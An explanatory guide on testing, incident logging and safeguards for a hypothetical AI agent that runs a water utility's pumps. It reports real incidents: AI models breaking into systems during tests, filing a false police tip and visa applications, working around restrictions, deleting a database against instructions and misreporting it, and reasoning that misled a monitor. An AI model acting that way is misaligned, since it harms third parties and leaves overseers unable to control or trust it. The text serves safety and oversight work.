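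Forecasting can estimate risk across more prompts than developers have tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad answer, fitted a line to the ten riskiest prompts and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later prompts will resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful when attackers adapt or customers find new uses.

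OpenAI has checked its forecasts of bad replies against real use. In a study covering about 1.3 million conversations, Williams and colleagues made the forecasts by having a new model write the next reply in conversations from an earlier model and counting the bad replies. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and later found in 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same, though they did better for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. The method also can't reliably detect behaviours rarer than about 1 in 33,000.

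A benchmark from November 2026 suggests that these methods still need much improvement. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used a billion responses from a small model to test which methods could produce realistic examples of the model's rare behaviours with little compute. None could, even though the behaviours occurred between once in 10 and once in 100,000 responses.

The company can already replay old tickets through each new version, which is a simple form of OpenAI's method, and apply splitting to the tank levels. But even a 156-fold reduction, the largest that Kim and colleagues measured, would only shorten the 34,000 years of operation that SIL 4 requires to about 220 years.

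### What has to supplement testing

The easiest safeguard to add is a limit on what the agent can do. A short program between the agent and the pumps could reject any setting the agent chooses that would take the hospital's tank below its reserve. Engineers can check a few dozen lines of code far more thoroughly than they can check a language model.

The limiter also makes the number of tests manageable. Suppose the agent proposes a dangerous setting in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, and the limiter lets through 1 in 1,000 of those. If the two fail independently, a dangerous setting reaches the pumps once in a million decisions, or about once in 19 years, which is within SIL 1. The company could support the two rates with about 6,000 tests in total instead of 1.8 million.

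That calculation holds only if the two programs fail independently. If both read the same level sensor, and its faulty readings cause both to err once in 20,000 decisions, they will fail together about every five months. The limiter therefore needs its own sensor, preferably of a different kind, such as a float switch.

Writing the limiter separately from the agent's software doesn't guarantee that the two will fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that inputs that are difficult for one team are often difficult for another. Testing may not reveal the problem, either. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, the company could test them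 for 100 years and probably never see it happen.

The company should expand the system's use only as fast as its record of operation without failure grows. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 90 days without a failure give a 90% chance of another 10 days, but only a 50% chance of another 90. The company could start with one station that doesn't supply a hospital, where a failure would do less harm. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommend pilot studies before widespread use, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

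After release, the company should keep checking the rate it claimed. Williams and colleagues did this by scoring real conversations with the same automatic judges they had used for their forecasts. The pump agent makes about 4,300 decisions a month, so if it proposes a dangerous setting in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, the limiter should block about four or fewer. If the limiter blocks twenty, either the tests were too easy or something has changed, and the company should return control to the operators until it knows which. Each blocked setting is also a near miss and should be recorded in the incident log.

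## Incident logs: from a shared file to protected evidence

At stage A, the hypothetical company can keep its incident log in a shared file that one engineer reads in a few minutes a week. At stage C, it may have to explain a pump failure to the utility months later, using records that its own agents could have altered. A longer incident form won't help if nobody noticed the failure or the evidence is gone.

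### One near miss, from the pump to the closed entry

Suppose the pump agent makes a mistake at 02:10 on a Sunday. It tries to stop Pump 2, which fills the hospital's tank, because its notes list Pump 5 as available to take over. But a repair crew took Pump 5 apart on Saturday. The limiter, the short program that checks every setting, blocks the command because the tank would fall below its reserve. The agent tries twice more with slightly different timings, then leaves Pump 2 running, so nobody loses water.

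| Step | What happens | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence, Sunday 02:10 | The limiter blocks three commands | Without a limiter, the tank drains and no error message appears |
| Detection, Monday 09:00 | An engineer reads the weekend's list of blocked commands | Reading the list is nobody's job |
| Entry, Monday 09:20 | The engineer opens an entry and copies the event log to the incident folder | The engineer thinks "the limiter worked" and writes nothing |
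| Severity rating, Monday 09:30 | No harm, but the hospital could have lost its supply | The engineer rates only the harm, so the entry waits behind spelling mistakes |
| Cause analysis, Monday to Wednesday | Two engineers and an operator trace the note about Pump 5 | They stop at "the agent made an error" |
| Fix, Thursday | The agents now get each pump's status from the maintenance software and cannot edit it | The team adds a warning to the instructions and leaves the old notes in place |
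| Check, the following week | The team replays Sunday night with the fix in place | A quiet week passes for proof |

Detection took almost 31 hours, during which the agent kept working from the same notes. An automatic alert for any blocked command that affects the hospital would have cut this to minutes.

Ezell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of factor that can cause an incident. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. One system factor on Sunday was that either agent could write to the shared notes and no note expired. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters in use, such as Friday's outdated note about Pump 5. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The pump agent treated an old note as current, then responded to a refusal by changing the timing. Ezell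 and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. Each kind of factor needs a different repair, and a team that stops its analysis at the cognitive error will probably just reword the instructions.

The agent's written reasoning can help explain what it did, but it is weak evidence of the cause. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems because a misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic stated that the models appeared to have believed the targets were part of a simulation, since their reasoning repeatedly described the targets that way. On September 9, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements.

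In between, Anthropic had rerun the models from chosen points in the record, changing the evidence they were given. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

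The water company can run a simpler version of this experiment in its simulator. It restarts the pump agent from 02:09 twenty times with the original note and twenty times with the note changed to "Pump 5: dismantled". If the agent tries to stop Pump 2 in 18 of the runs with the original note and none of the runs with the changed one, the note was a cause. If it still tries in 15 of the runs with the changed note, the engineers have to look for other causes. This works only if the event log holds the agent's full input at 02:09.

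The same replay can test whether a fix worked. At stage A the company closed the entry about the two pumps after a week without a repeat, but an error that occurs at random about once a month has a 79% chance of not occurring in a given week. A replay may also show that a problem has become less frequent but still occurs. When Anthropic ran a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

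### What the event log has to hold

*Beyond Predictable Paths* drew on 23 experts to list what investigators need after an attack on an AI agent. The list emphasizes memory reads and writes, the chain of delegation, and messages between agents more than Ezell and colleagues did, because any of these can carry an attacker's instructions. They can also carry an honest mistake, as the note about Pump 5 did.

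The company could build up its event log like this:

| | Stage A | Stage B adds | Stage C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Instructions and tickets | Messages from other agents | Tank levels and pressures at that moment |
| Memory | None, if the agent starts afresh each morning | Every note an agent reads or writes, with its author and time | A copy that no agent can change |
| Tools | Each query and its response | Tools available, tools used, and the account behind each call | The pump's state before and after each command, and the limiter's answer |
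| Autonomy | Whether the planner opened the ticket | Which orders went out without approval | The autonomy the design allows, and the autonomy the agent had at the time |
| Delegation | Not needed | The person or agent that started each task | The operator on duty |
| Versions | Model, instructions and code | The same for each agent | Settings needed to repeat the run |

The autonomy row contains the most serious finding about Sunday night. The design requires an operator to confirm every pump setting, but the agent proposes one every ten minutes, or 48 in an eight-hour shift, and the night shift had switched on automatic approval in February. *Beyond Predictable Paths* calls the autonomy a system has by design "theoretical autonomy" and the autonomy it has in practice "effective autonomy". In the company's grading, the difference raises stage C from ASIL B to ASIL D. An investigator who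 read only the design documents would assume that an operator had approved the commands.

The log needs to make the same distinction between the tools an agent can use and the ones it did use, since an agent may have access to ten and use two. When several agents work for several people, the log also needs to show which account made each call. If the work-order agent logs in as the planner, the maintenance software records the agent's mistakes under the planner's name.

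The experts' list is based on their judgement, and nobody has yet measured how much each field helps an investigation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* does not settle which fields should be compulsory, and it warns that too much paperwork can itself cause failures. A company of five should have software fill in every row of the table so that its engineers can spend their time on the incident log. At stage C, that log also needs separate fields for the times of occurrence, detection and notification, a second severity rating, and the name of whoever checked the fix.

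### Rating what could have happened

The company should rate each event twice, once for what happened and once for the worst result that could plausibly have followed. The higher rating determines the response. It can reuse the severity levels from its grading of hazards:

| Level | Worst plausible result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A delayed repair | Enter it the same day and discuss it at the weekly review |
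| S2 | A district without water for several hours | Suspend the function that failed and find the cause within a week |
| S3 | Unsafe water, or a hospital without supply | Return the pumps to the ten-line script at once, preserve the records, and review the cause with the utility's engineers |

The Sunday event caused no harm, but its second rating is S3. With enough imagination, an engineer could rate almost any event S3, so the entry should also name the safeguards that prevented harm. On Sunday, the limiter was the only one. The event would have been less alarming if the operator had also been checking every setting.

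An incident log should rate the agent's behaviour as well as the consequences. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organisation that evaluates AI models, scores how far each agent knowingly exceeded its task (overreach) and what it did to avoid detection (deception). Of 44 incidents, 25 involved both. METR collected cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, so the proportion doesn't show how often ordinary agents hide what they do. But the overlap gives the company a reason to investigate concealment even after a harmless event, because an agent that hides its actions makes the rest of the log less reliable.

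### Events that people see but do not report

The operators knew in February that the pump agent was running without confirmation, and nobody told the company. Incidents often go unreported in hospitals too. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, with hospitals' incident reports. Staff had reported only 14% of the harmful events. They did not regard about 62% as reportable, and another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had not this time.

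The first group comes from unclear definitions, and the company can reduce it with examples. The instruction "Call us if you change how the agent's settings get approved" might have prompted a call about automatic approval, while "Report anything unsafe" would not have. The second group more often comes from lack of time, fear, or doubt that reporting achieves anything.

People can learn more from near misses than from harmful events because near misses are more common. Barach and Small reviewed reporting systems in several industries for the *BMJ* in 2000 and put near misses at 3 to 300 times the number of harmful events. Near misses are also easier to keep quiet about, because they hurt no one and so raise no questions.

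Aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of a failure to share a warning between airlines. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misreading the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

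The US aviation regulator, the FAA, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA warns that report counts do not measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

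Five people can't report anonymously to each other, so the company can copy only part of this. It can let the utility's operators report to someone at the utility who doesn't manage them and who passes on the event without the name. Confidentiality can coexist with a duty to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to EU aviation rules that combine compulsory and voluntary reporting with the removal of names and a "just culture", in which staff are not punished for honest mistakes but are punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations.

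A blameless review applies the same idea to the analysis of causes. Reviewers assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, and ask why their actions made sense at the time. If the company blames the night shift for switching on automatic approval, the next shift will learn to hide it. In a blameless review, the reviewers would find that 48 requests a night are too many for an operator with other work. The company could then ask for confirmation only when a change affects the hospital or exceeds a set size. The review should still record who did what, because the engineers need this to reconstruct the night's events.

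Better reporting makes a log longer, which can look like worse safety. Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units in 1996, expecting better-led teams to make fewer. Those teams had higher recorded error rates, which Edmondson attributed to their nurses feeling able to talk about mistakes. If the utility judges the company by the number of incidents in its log, the company will record fewer of them whether or not the pumps become safer.

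Even staff who are willing to report incidents miss many of them. Classen and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three hospitals. Together the methods found 393 harmful events. Voluntary reports had captured four of these, while reviewers who searched the records for warning signs, such as a dose of an antidote, found 354. The reviewers read the parts of the record around each sign rather than every page, and a doctor confirmed what they found.

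### When there are too many runs to read

Software that looks for warning signs becomes necessary once agents produce more records than people can read. Suppose the company's agents complete 10,000 runs and 20 of them contain a serious error. The engineers read a random 1%, or 100 runs. Each bad run has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of seeing at least one is about:

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

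More than four times out of five, the engineers would find no bad runs and might conclude that all is well. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would have to read about 1,390 runs, which would take 116 hours at five minutes each.

Now suppose a program flags 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The engineers get 118 runs to read, 18 of them bad. Reading them takes about ten hours, only slightly longer than reading the random sample, and five such samples would contain one bad run on average.

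At stage C, the program can check for blocked commands, repeated attempts after a refusal, tank levels outside their usual range, and settings that an operator reversed. These checks don't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

That independence matters because an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as a person. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of its three main incidents. The monitors that ran after the fact and relied on the models' written reasoning caught two incidents but would have missed the third, which involved Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

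To estimate how much the flagging program misses, the engineers can plant 50 runs with known errors and count how many it flags. If it flags 45, its true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%. A random sample of the unflagged runs won't provide this estimate, because the two remaining bad runs are among almost 9,900 others. The engineers should still read some random runs, since this can reveal a fault that no rule describes, if the fault is common enough.

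Anthropic's search for break-ins in 2026 shows how large this work can get. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August, while preparing records for an outside investigation by METR, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

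Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken people nearly 400 years of full-time work at five minutes each. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

All this took place after the event. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked Anthropic a second time whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23. It also asked whether network logs existed and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". A small company can answer the last question by naming the log reviewer on its release checklist.

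### The false murder tip and the visa applications

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running a test in which it invented example tasks for random web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene.

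ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the time the model submitted the tip and the dates Anthropic found it and told the police. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a test model had also submitted 20 visa applications through the public form on the US State Department's website.

| | Occurred | Anthropic detected it | Anthropic told the agency |
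|---|---|---|---|
| False murder tip | July 18, 11:27 p.m. | September 28, 72 days later | October 7, 9 days after detection |
| One visa application | May | Late September, about four to five months later | October 8 |
| 19 visa applications | August | Late September, three to nine weeks later | October 8 |

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, and 72 of them passed before Anthropic found the tip, so even an immediate report would have reached the police more than ten weeks late. On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. Anthropic found the tip four weeks after that announcement.

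The police could not have shortened the delay much. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that they found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic called. It had gone to spam and never reached investigators. The State Department likewise processed none of the visa applications. An organisation that receives a false form has little reason to suspect that it came from an AI company's test, so whoever runs the agent has to detect most of these incidents.

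Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

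The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, called the use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent". It told AI companies that notification was "not optional", though Curi and colleagues note that its statement specified no penalties. Anthropic and the officials could agree on every fact and still disagree about severity, because Anthropic was rating the outcome and the officials were also rating the conduct. The outcome in Philadelphia depended on a spam filter or something like it. Without it, a detective might have spent days looking for an invented suspect, or questioned a real person who fit the description. If an incident log rated actual and potential harm separately, the first rating would be low and the second much higher.

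Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", its term for working around a restriction instead of stopping. That explains the fees and the link shorteners better than the murder tip. ABC News reports that Anthropic's test instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid sending an ordinary form. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the missing rule and the live website were contextual factors. The model also failed to recognise what a false statement to the police could do, which is an error of understanding.

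Anthropic's repairs addressed more than one of these factors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the company shut down the test process and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it had confirmed that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Anderson reports that Anthropic was also changing its training. Of these measures, only cutting off internet access would work against a form, a fee or a loophole nobody has thought of, but it also prevents tests that need the real web.

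### The US government's key practices

In the same month, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on incidents like these, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's name for AI. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

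The guidance defines an SI control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies can be explicit or implicit, and the event counts even if it affects no one outside the operator. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

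The false murder tip probably qualifies as a control incident. No written rule forbade using the form, but the ban on false statements to the police is a very clear implicit policy. The Sunday event at the water company looks like a near miss, because the agent kept trying after the limiter had blocked its command.

The two merged tickets of 14 October would be neither, because the summariser made an error but stayed within its task and broke no control. If the company adopted the agencies' definition for its whole log, it would lose the entry from which it learned about repeated pump numbers. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking, such as by hiding instructions in a ticket, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. They may still be a cybersecurity incident, in which the system is the target instead of the source. The company should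 therefore keep its broader definition and mark control incidents as one class within it.

NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set severity criteria and a scoring method for incidents and near misses before any occur. They list severity scores as an area for future work, so the company has no official scale to adopt.

The other practices follow an incident through five stages:

| Stage | Practices | What the company could do at stage C |
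|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness | Limit each agent's access, and rehearse a night-time failure with the operators |
| Detect | Monitoring; testing and securing the monitors | Plant known errors to measure the flagging program |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; stopping the activity | Save the agents' notes, and return the pumps to the ten-line script |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | Restart only after a successful replay and the consent of the utility's engineer |
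| Report | Affected parties, government, public | Phone the utility first |

The two practices under "Respond" can conflict. An agent's working context may exist only while it runs, so switching it off can destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. But in the case of the hospital's tank, there is no time for an engineer to copy files first. Continuously saving the context to another machine preserves the evidence without delaying the shutdown.

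Recovery also needs a rule against restarting too early. The utility will want its agent back on Monday morning, and correcting the old note about Pump 5 takes seconds. But that correction would leave every other outdated note and the automatic approval in place. The company should look for both before it reconnects the pumps.

The agencies also recommend a way for outsiders to report incidents. The company received its first useful report this way, when the shift supervisor phoned about the leaking pump.

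### Keeping the records intact

How long the company needs its event logs depends on how long a fault can stay hidden. The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that this may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January and was discovered no earlier than August, so a company that deleted its records after six months would have lost the transcript.

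Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation begins, or setting a longer period from the start if failures could be severe. A summariser's logs might need to be kept for six months. At stage C, some faults appear only in freezing weather, so an engineer comparing one winter with the last needs well over a year of records. Storage is affordable because the pump agent makes about 52,000 decisions a year, and at one megabyte each, their records would fit on a memory card. Opening an incident entry should also stop automatic deletion of the records it refers to.

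Privacy limits how much the company should keep. Maintenance tickets contain the names, addresses and phone numbers of residents who reported leaks. The company can replace these with codes and store the key separately, for use only in an investigation. It also has to separate what it records from what it shares. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted extracts in incident reports and making the full logs available to investigators on request. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds that an attacker could provoke an incident to make a company publish confidential details in its report. The paper suggests using broad categories instead of free text in shared reports, because a narrow description can identify someone. If the district has only one hospital, "hospital supply, night shift" may identify the operator.

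The records must also be protected from tampering. Agents can alter logs if a developer or attacker sets them up to do so. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four break-ins, but METR's catalogue contains many cases of deception. The simplest protection is to have software outside the agent write the log, using an account the agent cannot access.

A hash chain can then reveal later changes. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single letter changes. The software computes each code from the new entry and the previous code:

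$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

If somebody edits entry 500, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the edit by recalculating those codes, so the company should send the latest code to the utility every day. An altered log would then not match the codes the utility already holds.

The chain protects entries only after the software has written them. It cannot detect a false sensor reading, an event that nobody recorded, or the missing February call about automatic approval.

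## Connecting an AI system to a critical service

At stage C, a fault in the invented company's software can harm people who have never heard of the company. A wrong pump setting can leave a hospital without water, which may force it to cancel operations and move patients elsewhere. Stopping the system can also do harm. If the company switches off the pump agent while a pump is idle, a tank may drain. At stage A, by contrast, the company could switch off the summariser and the planner would read the tickets instead.

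The company rents the agent's language model from a supplier, so the agent can change even when neither the company nor the utility has modified it. Incidents at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, though they didn't involve AI agents, show how much damage one routine change can do.

### Advice, control and actions nobody can undo

In December 2025, CISA and other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes such as pumping. The guidance treats passive AI, which gives recommendations, differently from active AI, which influences control directly. Operators can put recommendations through their existing process for approving changes. Active AI needs more caution because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. The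 agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and points where a person has to step in.

They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments. In their overview of current uses, language models mostly work in office networks, on data exported from the control network. The pump agent would go well beyond those uses.

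CISA and its partners advise owners to check first whether an established technology would meet the need. Ordinary scheduling software can move pumping to the hours when electricity is cheap, so the company should be able to explain what its agent adds. The company could also have the agent only propose a pumping schedule each evening, which would give the operator one plan to review instead of 48 requests in a night shift. The operator would then have to handle a burst pipe without the agent's help, as operators do now.

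If the agent does act directly, its freedom should depend on whether people can undo its actions in time:

| Command | Can the utility undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow a pump at a station with a full tank | Yes, for many hours | The agent, within fixed limits |
| Stop the pump that fills the hospital's tank | Yes, until the tank falls to its reserve | The operator, on the agent's proposal |
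| Stop every pump that supplies a district | No. Contaminated groundwater may enter the pipes, and restarting the pumps won't remove it | The operator, with a second person |
| Run a pump without water | No. The pump may be ruined within minutes | Nobody: the limiter always blocks it |

In the second row, the utility must restart the pump before the hospital's tank falls to its reserve. If the tank is one metre above the reserve and the level falls by 25 centimetres an hour, the utility has four hours. That time helps only if someone notices the problem. In the Sunday near miss, no engineer read the list of blocked commands for almost 31 hours.

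### Knight Capital: a release that missed one server

Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million in 2012 began with an update to its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Feldman's summary of the regulator's case, says that a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and no other technician checked. The old code on that server had once stopped sending orders when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had since moved the feature that did this and never retested the code.

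According to an order issued by the US securities regulator, the SEC, the router made over four million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those coming in. Even a crude comparison would have revealed the error almost at once. Before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

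Knight's staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made things worse by activating the faulty old code on those servers too. Returning to the previous version is usually the safest response to a bad release, but it wasn't safe here because nobody had tested how that version would handle the new orders.

### CrowdStrike: an update that reached everyone at once

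CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, it released a small update to help detect new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of "regular operations". According to The Hacker News (2024), the update relied on a definition with 21 inputs, but the program interpreting it received only 20. The program tried to read the missing input from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

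CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March when it released the update, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Many could not start properly to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the release.

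Several checks could have caught the mismatch, such as testing this particular update on a real Windows machine. A staged release would have limited the damage whatever the fault. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The Stack quotes the company's plan to test each new update on a small group first, then extend it to larger groups or withdraw it. The company also gave customers more control over when they receive such updates.

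*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses the Knight and CrowdStrike failures to dispute one of DeepMind's premises, that an AI would need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled people to cause severe harm. Nobody concealed anything in either case. The systems had privileged access, and the ordinary controls failed. A pump agent that conceals nothing could also do great damage by mistake if it had the same kind of access.

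### Map what depends on what

CISA and its partners recommend an inventory of every AI component and the components that rely on it. The company should draw it up with the utility and note, for each item, how long the service can continue if that item fails.

At stage C, the pump agent depends on the model supplier, an internet connection, the level sensors, the maintenance software and an electricity price feed. Losing the price feed costs money but doesn't endanger anyone. If the maintenance software fails, the agent may try to use a dismantled pump within minutes. The utility's customers also differ in how much they depend on the pumps, since a house can go without water for a few hours but a hospital with a dialysis unit may not be able to.

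The inventory should also show what components share. For example, if the agent and the alarms on the operator's screen use the same internet connection, one broken cable would disable the agent and prevent the operator from finding out.

### Set limits outside the model

The company's limiter already blocks any setting that would take the hospital's tank below its reserve. Knight's losses suggest that it should also reject any setting that is not on the operator's approved list, and stop the agent if the agent behaves abnormally. The agent normally makes six decisions an hour, so the limiter could switch control of the pumps to the ten-line script after twelve commands in an hour or after a second attempt at a blocked command. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's commentary, also recommends controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

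CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent access to the network. An agent that changes pump settings needs some access, so the limiter should be its only route into the network.

An instruction in a prompt is a much weaker limit. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Afterwards, Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Separating the databases protects the live data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

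### Keep a manual fallback and rehearse it

CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. A manual fallback can therefore get worse over the years even if no one changes it.

The ten-line script is the company's automatic fallback, but it reads the same level sensor as the agent, so a stuck sensor would give both a false reading. The company should connect the limiter's float switch to the script too, so that a low float starts the pump whatever the sensor reads. The script should also start pumps one at a time, because a sudden change in flow can cause a pressure surge that bursts the pipes.

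If the script also fails, somebody has to drive to the station and start the pump by hand. The utility should rehearse this at night, switching the agent off at a bad moment with a pump already stopped. The drill needs to finish within the four-hour margin. If it takes five hours because the only person with a key is on holiday, the manual fallback is too slow to protect the hospital. Operators could also run one station without the agent for a shift each month to keep in practice.

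### Release in stages

CISA and its partners recommend starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then to live operation. The company would therefore test a new version of the agent in the simulator, then on a spare pump controller in the workshop. Next, the agent can run at a real station in "shadow mode", in which it proposes settings but the limiter blocks every command. Engineers can then compare its proposals with what the operators did.

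How long the agent should control only its first station depends on how quickly its failures would appear. CrowdStrike's fault would have appeared within minutes on the first few machines. A pumping error may appear only after a full day of high and low demand. A two-week trial in June would miss a fault involving frozen valves, which will not appear before winter.

Later versions should follow the same steps, even if the company considers the changes minor. The company can shorten the stages for a change in the wording of a report, but it should never update every station on the same night.

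### Control changes, including the supplier's

Change control means that nobody alters a live system without a record, a review, a test and a way to undo the change. At stage C, it should cover the agents' instructions, tools and permissions, the limiter's settings and the rules for approval. It would have covered the night shift's decision in February to switch on automatic approval. Somebody must also check the result of each change, as Knight's missed server shows. Software at each pumping station can report which version it is running, and the limiter can refuse commands from any version that the utility has not approved.

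Changes by the model's supplier are harder to control. Electricity companies in North America must record how their important systems are configured and track changes to that record. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that an update to a supplier's model can change how a tool behaves without altering anything in the record. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy with an interest in such problems, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that suppliers may update a model without the knowledge of the company that built a product on it.

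Even if the supplier promises a fixed model version, the water company should check each day that the model still behaves the same way. It could replay 200 past situations in the simulator and count how often the agent chooses its usual setting. If the agent normally does so in 95% of cases, the average count is 190. The company could return the pumps to the script whenever the count is 180 or lower. Assuming the cases are independent, an unchanged agent would score that low only about once a year.

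### Agree who logs and who responds

A pump failure could involve the model's supplier, the company and the utility, and each holds records that the others lack. Official guidance on how they should divide the work is incomplete. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, the organisations that deploy their models, and users as future work.

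Until then, owners and suppliers have to settle the question in their contracts. CISA and its partners suggest that owners of critical infrastructure ask suppliers for a list of software components, details of every AI feature, and limits on how the supplier uses the owners' data. The supplier should also promise to tell owners if it finds that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate actions. Owners should be able to switch off AI features themselves, and should ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection.

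At stage C, the agreement could look like this:

| | Model supplier | Company | Utility |
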